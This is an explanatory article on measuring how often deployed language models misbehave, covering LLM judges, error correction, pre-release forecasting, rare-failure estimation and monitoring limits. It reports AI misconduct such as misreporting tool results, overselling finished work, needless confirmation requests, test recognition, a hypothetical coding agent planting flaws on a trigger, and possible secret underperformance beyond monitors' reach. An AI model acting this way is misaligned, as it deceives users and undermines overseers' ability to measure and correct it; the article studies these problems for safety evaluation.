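Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use a second language model as a judge. They draw a random sample of production traffic (users' real requests and the system's replies) and have the judge check each reply against a written definition of the misbehavior. The measured rate is the share of replies the judge flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a judge to look for harmful posts at Pinterest is about 15 times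 faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much.

A judge can also look for problems that nobody has defined in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then to assess whether the chatbot had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the chatbot promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Like users' complaints, such searches can reveal new types of misbehavior but don't reliably measure how common they are. The searches can also miss harmful replies that please the user.

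Even with a random sample, the measured rate can be far from the prevalence, the true share of cases with the misbehavior. The difference depends on the judge's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. If the prevalence is 0.1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag about 1.1% of cases, roughly 11 times the prevalence.

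| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the misbehavior | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Without it | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 | 98,911 |

The measured rate is 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct. The judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, but there are so many of these that the false alarms outnumber the real cases.

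False alarms also make real changes hard to see. If a new model misbehaved five times as often, the measured rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.45%. And a harmless change in what users ask for can make a model look worse. When GPT-5.5 got a low score on a test for hateful content, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

### Correcting the rate

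If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it out for language models:

prevalence = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, which is 0.1%. The top of the fraction removes the false alarms, and the bottom allows for the cases the judge missed.

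The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the judge's specificity is really 98.9%, the measured rate will be 1.19%, and an analyst who believes the specificity is 99% will calculate a prevalence of 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the same analyst will calculate a prevalence slightly below zero.

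People would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations to estimate a specificity near 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point. When misbehavior is rare, checking the judge's flags takes less work. Reviewing all 1,089 flags would identify the 90 real cases and show that the prevalence is at least about 0.09%. It would not find the ten cases that the judge missed, but it would remove the false positives, which are the larger source of error.

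Comparing two systems is harder still. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two versions of a system, with 48 labeled conversations for each. The 95% interval for the difference between their corrected rates ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, so the study could not determine which version was better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why it is risky to reduce labeling by estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model. The denominator of the correction formula, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. A smaller J magnifies any error in the numerator. When two language models answered biology exam questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for the first model's answers and only 0.09 for the second's. On these questions, a comparison that used the same error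 rates for both models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

### Too many flags or too few

Two papers from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether false alarms or missed violations matter more. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues estimate the share of views that go to posts violating a policy. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts will nearly double the measured rate. They therefore designed their judge mainly to avoid false alarms, and they treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have rerun the judge and experts have checked the most influential cases. They normally publish the uncorrected rate internally, and use the Rogan-Gladen method to correct for the judge's errors only when the false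 alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The false alarms are usually borderline posts, so the inflated figure still reflects something users might dislike.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A built-in automated judge checked simulated conversations with the agent. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the judge had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, none of which the judge had caught.

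The judge's notes described many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a possible bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the customer's cart or in how the agent confirmed an order. But the judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The final pass-or-fail verdict ignored those scores and depended on whether the agent crashed, failed to reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. The failure rate of 0% therefore didn't reflect the faults in the judge's notes.

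Some defects are also hard to see in a single reply. One customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling a cart, then told the agent to confirm the order. A judge has to check the items already in the cart for dairy to know whether the agent should have objected.

The correction gives no useful estimate when the measured rate is zero, because the top of the formula is then zero or negative whatever the true prevalence. With a measured rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 20% and perfect specificity, it would give a prevalence of 50%. Zhang and colleagues offer such figures only as illustrations, because they did not measure the judge's specificity and their sensitivity figure is based on types of problem rather than conversations. The simulated customers were also unusually demanding, so the judge would probably catch a larger share of problems in ordinary use.

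The two papers are compatible because the misbehavior was rare at Pinterest and common in the ordering agent. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, false alarms and misses balance when the prevalence is about 9%. The measured rate is too high when the prevalence is below that point and too low when it is above. If the sensitivity is 20% and the specificity is still 99%, the balance point falls to about 1.2%. A reader therefore needs a rough idea of the prevalence to know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

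Human review is also an imperfect standard. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect.

### Forecasting misbehavior before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way at OpenAI to forecast a new model's rate of misbehavior before its release. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge based on GPT-5 then checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or encouraging self-harm. The other nine mostly covered failures of honesty or diligence, such as inventing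 facts or claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

After each release, the same judge examined the new model's real replies so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome. In all, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. Because one judge produced both figures, a good match shows that the method predicts the judge's verdicts, but not that those verdicts are right.

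Because the judge flags very few replies, its false alarm rate must also be very low. It flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for extremist content, so its specificity in that category must be at least about 99.995%, though most of those flags could still be wrong.

When the real rate of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. For harmful content, the researchers also had results from OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Of the 13 changes this large in the harmful content categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly and the older tests 7. In three of their six failures, the older tests predicted no change because they found no extremist replies from either model.

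Predicting the size of a rate was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure. The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some types of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, though, so a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly too.

The researchers tested that simple forecast directly. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in replies per 100,000.

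| Misbehavior | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misstating what its tools did | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

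The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measured how surprising the real counts would have been if the forecast were correct, so common types of misbehavior influenced it most. Without the poor forecast for invented facts, the simulation would have had the better average. It was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9, but a developer does not know in advance which categories will change that much.

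The researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rules before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, although they revised the forecasts after its release. They later found that they had entered the previous model's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Before they corrected this, the simulation appeared slightly ahead.

### The calculator error

The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. That rate corresponds to about 250 cases in the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, too many for chance to explain the difference.

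To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. If the forecast had failed because users were now asking for different things, the rate in these new answers should have matched the real rate. Much of the error remained, which suggested that the simulation differed from the live product, for example in how the browser behaved. They estimated that without those differences, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They think the main cause was a separate system for generating the simulated replies, and they have since fixed it.

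OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before releasing models. Its error on calculator hacking suggests that a low forecast offers little reassurance about behavior that depends on tools. The method did better at discovering calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, an automated search of the replies found the behavior.

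### New problems and excluded traffic

The researchers also searched the real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehavior and found none. They calculated that their search could rule out any new type that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000. A type occurring at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that their search would always notice a type that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%.

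The threshold is high for a popular product. In a service that gives a billion replies a day, a problem just below it would occur more than 28,000 times daily. The threshold also holds only if the automated search never misses a type of problem with ten cases. The main evidence for this is that the search found calculator hacking, which was fairly common. If the search recognized only a fifth of cases, as it did with the ordering agent, the threshold would rise to about 0.014%.

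Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, account for this problem in their sample sizes. They wanted to rule out flaws in more than 5% of the records from tests of AI agents. Under the 3/n rule, a reviewer who notices every flaw would need to check 60 records and find none. The researchers assumed that people notice 80% of flaws and automated scanners 50%, which raises the number of records to 75 for people and 120 for scanners.

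OpenAI's figures also leave out a lot of its traffic. The ChatGPT samples exclude Enterprise customers, other companies' products that use OpenAI's models, and the coding agent Codex. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Users may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat when they discuss a sensitive matter. The published rates describe ordinary consumer conversations, and rates elsewhere could be higher or lower.

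### When the rate changes but the model does not

In a typical category of misbehavior, the weekly rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next. The difference between models tended to be larger than the variation within a deployment only in the categories with the most variation.

OpenAI sometimes changed its models' instructions during a deployment, which could explain part of this. Users also change what they ask for. If students return to school in September and ask for more help with essays, a chatbot may invent more sources even though nobody has altered it. A similar shift in the mix of cases produces Simpson's paradox.

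A difference between two models' real rates is therefore weak evidence that one behaves better, especially if they were in use at different times of year. Giving both models the same conversations removes this problem. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period and concluded that more recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Can outsiders check the rates?

Only the developer can replay its private conversations. Outsiders can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

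In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with OpenAI's private figures. The public data gave a rough guide to which problems were common and which were rare, but the forecasts could be far off, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the companion paper, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

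In six categories related to work with tools, such as misreporting what a tool did, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's written reasoning either, so the researchers hid it from the judge in a second test. The average error for dishonest and careless behavior rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For replies that concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a judge often needs the reasoning to know the model was unsure.

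The public data reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, so old conversations can reveal a new model's peculiar faults. But this check was possible only because OpenAI compared the results with its own records. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and the ranking closely matched one from a test based on invented scenarios. Both methods may measure serious misbehavior, or both may mostly measure ordinary faults such as inaccuracy, and it is impossible to tell which without the other companies' private rates.

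### Coding agents

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, and each depends on files and programs that a saved conversation does not contain. Rerunning those actions on live systems would be dangerous because a new model might delete something. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in sessions from OpenAI's own staff. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses, and read-only network access.

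A judge then saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and guessed which was real. The simulated ending fooled the judge 49.5% of the time with all this help, close to the 50% expected from perfect imitation, and 11.6% of the time without it. This makes forecasts for coding agents look feasible, although OpenAI's employees may use the agents differently than its customers do.

In 2026, researchers examined a public collection of real coding sessions and found that agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of them. GPT-5.4 misrepresented finished work in about 0.26% of its ChatGPT replies. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first is per session and a session contains many replies. At 0.26% per reply, a session with seven independent replies would have a 1.8% chance of containing at least one such claim.

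The 1.8% also depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of sessions even if no agent had oversold anything. The rate is good evidence of a real problem only if the judge's false positive rate is below 1%.

### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures would be so harmful that a developer needs to know about them even if they almost never happen. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need a sample of about 30 million conversations and a judge that would recognize the failure.

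Asking a model each test question only once can also hide how often it fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once. When each was asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

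To estimate such small probabilities without 10,000 attempts, the researchers used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in five. In 1,000 attempts, the altered model produces it about 200 times. Each one counts as 0.0005 of a failure (0.0001 ÷ 0.2), so together they count as 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 attempts gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, this method needed one-twentieth to one-tenth as many samples as ordinary counting.

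*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a failure survives safety training. One model had learned to compare secret codes without revealing information through the time the comparison took. It typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, which the researchers point out gives only an upper limit on its failure rate. They reversed the effect of the training until mistakes became common, measured how quickly mistakes became rarer as they restored it, and extended that trend to the fully trained model. With about 1,000 labeled attempts, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000.

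Even rarer events have mostly been studied in the laboratory. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only in models with one to four layers, which are far smaller than a commercial chatbot. The best method depended on which kind of mistake would do more harm. One method tended to overestimate, which may suit an auditor worried about a catastrophe, while another was usually more accurate but sometimes gave dangerously low estimates.

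These methods require someone to define failure in advance, and most need access to the model's internal activity or its exact word probabilities. Angell and colleagues and Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the risk for particular requests, not for everything users ask. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could predict the average risk for new requests from the tested requests, but only if the two sets were similar.

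A developer can sample risky conversations more often and then give them less weight when calculating the overall rate. Pinterest already does this with posts, using an automated score to sample more of those likely to break a rule. The weighting keeps the final rate representative. If the score is low for an unfamiliar kind of harm, the rate is still correct on average, but the sample will rarely contain a case of that harm.

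### Rare triggers and hidden conduct

An average is least useful when a system misbehaves only in special circumstances. Suppose a coding agent inserts a security flaw whenever it works for one company, and that company sends one request in a million. The agent's overall rate of misbehavior is 0.0001%, far below OpenAI's detection threshold. A random sample of 700,000 requests would have about a 50% chance of containing none from that company.

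Separate rates for each customer would expose the problem if the judge could recognize the flaw. An auditor who suspected the trigger could find the problem faster by giving the agent the same task under two company names, as in a counterfactual audit of a résumé screener. Without that suspicion, the auditor would have too many possible triggers to test.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments. In alignment tests, which measure whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, the model's reasoning included discussion of how it was being checked in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

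The newsletter Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had recognized tests so often that the evaluation group Apollo considered the model's low rates of misbehavior weak evidence either way. This is a strong argument for measuring misbehavior in production traffic or realistic replays of it. Real traffic does not remove the problem entirely, since a model could assume that it is always being watched.

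Measured rates also depend on whether the judge can see the misbehavior. OpenAI's judge classifies a claim as an invented fact only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If a new model stopped writing down such doubts, the measured rate would fall even if the model misled users just as often. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably not catch the model secretly underperforming on purpose.

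If a judge never recognizes a certain kind of misbehavior, its flags for that behavior are all false alarms and don't measure how common it is. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot help, because estimating the judge's sensitivity requires confirmed cases, and human reviewers may have missed those too. A developer could train a model to misbehave in a known way, mix its conversations with ordinary ones, and count how many of them the judge catches. That would measure the judge's sensitivity to the planted behavior, which may be easier to spot than behavior a model learned during training to hide.
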